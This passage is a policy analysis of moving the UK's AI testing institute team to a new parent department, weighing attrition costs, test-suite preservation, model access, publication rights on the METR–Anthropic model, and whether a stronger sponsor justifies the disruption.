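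Keeping existing allowances costs the new parent department nothing beyond the team's current budget. Raising everyone's pay is harder to justify. Each departure loses nine months of a researcher's time, worth about £79,000 at a salary of £105,000. An extra £5,000 a year for all 100 people would cost £500,000, so it would have to prevent six or seven departures a year to save that much in working time. Paying £20,000 each to the five people who know one test suite would cost £100,000, not much more than the value of the time lost when one person leaves, and could keep the suite usable.

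Keeping the team together would mainly preserve its institutional knowledge. If the new parent department spread the testers across policy teams, the people who built each test suite would probably stop working together, even if nobody resigned, and the prediction that staff could rerun eight in ten suites would be too optimistic. The team should also keep its secure computers and its place in the queue for computing time. If it has to wait for either, its researchers may be unable to test anything.

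Access to models depends on personal trust, so the team should keep the same named contacts for the first few months after the move and tell each company what will happen to its confidential material. Otherwise, a careful company might hold back its next model until it knows who can see the results.

For each suite, the team needs the grading code, the exact version of every model tested, the human completion times and notes on what went wrong. The best way to check these records is to have a colleague who did not build the suite rerun it before the move. At two weeks per suite, ten suites would take about five staff-months, far less than the 45 that a team loses with five excess leavers. This precaution could raise the memory prediction from eight suites in ten to all ten. Some knowledge would survive elsewhere anyway, because AISI has more than £15 million in grant funding for research,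 and the scientists who receive it will remember some of what AISI's staff have learned.

A right to publish would do little for testing itself, but it would let outsiders see whether the team was still testing well. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful model. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company could remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and whether METR's findings depended on it.

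A government could give its testers the same right. Ministers and companies could still remove dangerous or confidential details, but they could not hide that they had done so. The American centre could then at least have announced that it had completed a test and that officials had withheld the report. Some companies might share less under this term, which could make the prediction about access less reliable. But Anthropic accepted METR's conditions, which suggests that the risk is manageable.

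### Could a stronger parent be worth the disruption?

Supporters of the British move could accept all of this and still think the move worthwhile, because the disruption is temporary and a place beside the prime minister could bring the institute more money and attention for years.

Suppose the team loses 90 staff-months because attrition doubles for a year, but the new parent funds ten extra researchers from the day of the move. If they take six months to hire and work at half speed for another six, they make up the loss 18 months after the move. If half the team left instead, the same ten people would need almost three and a half years. They would cost about £1.2 million a year, including employers' pension contributions, which is a tiny part of the new money for AI security.

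At METR's rate, the length of the tasks that models can complete would double five times in 18 months, so it would be 32 times as long by the time the institute had made up for what it lost in the move. Recovering in 18 months would be good for an ordinary budget, but extra staff in 2028 can't test the models that companies release in early 2027. A strong parent department therefore helps most if it provides the money and permission to hire before people start to leave.

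Influence is harder to measure, but it could matter more than extra staff. A team that loses a tenth of its capacity but gets ministers to act on its warnings has probably done more for public safety than a larger team nobody listens to. The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell is an encouraging but not strong sign of influence.

The American centre's closer link to the White House has been less successful so far, and the order to stop publishing is only one reason. The centre tests models for the hacking ability that makes it necessary to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. But when the White House launched a programme to do this in July 2026, it did not name the centre among the participating federal bodies, according to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*.

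A powerful parent organisation may not want what a specialist team can do, as the radiation laboratory found. A government can also give a team a strong sponsor without moving it. Jade Leung's role under DSIT was one way to do this, and a written guarantee of money and access to ministers could have gone further.

The objection is therefore right about some moves, and evidence from the next year could show whether it is right about this one. By July 2027 the Cabinet Office should be able to name a decision that another department changed because of the institute's findings, and explain why DSIT could not have obtained that change. It should also be able to show that the institute received its share of the new money and was allowed to spend it on researchers. If it can do neither, the move will not have been worth even a small rise in staff departures.
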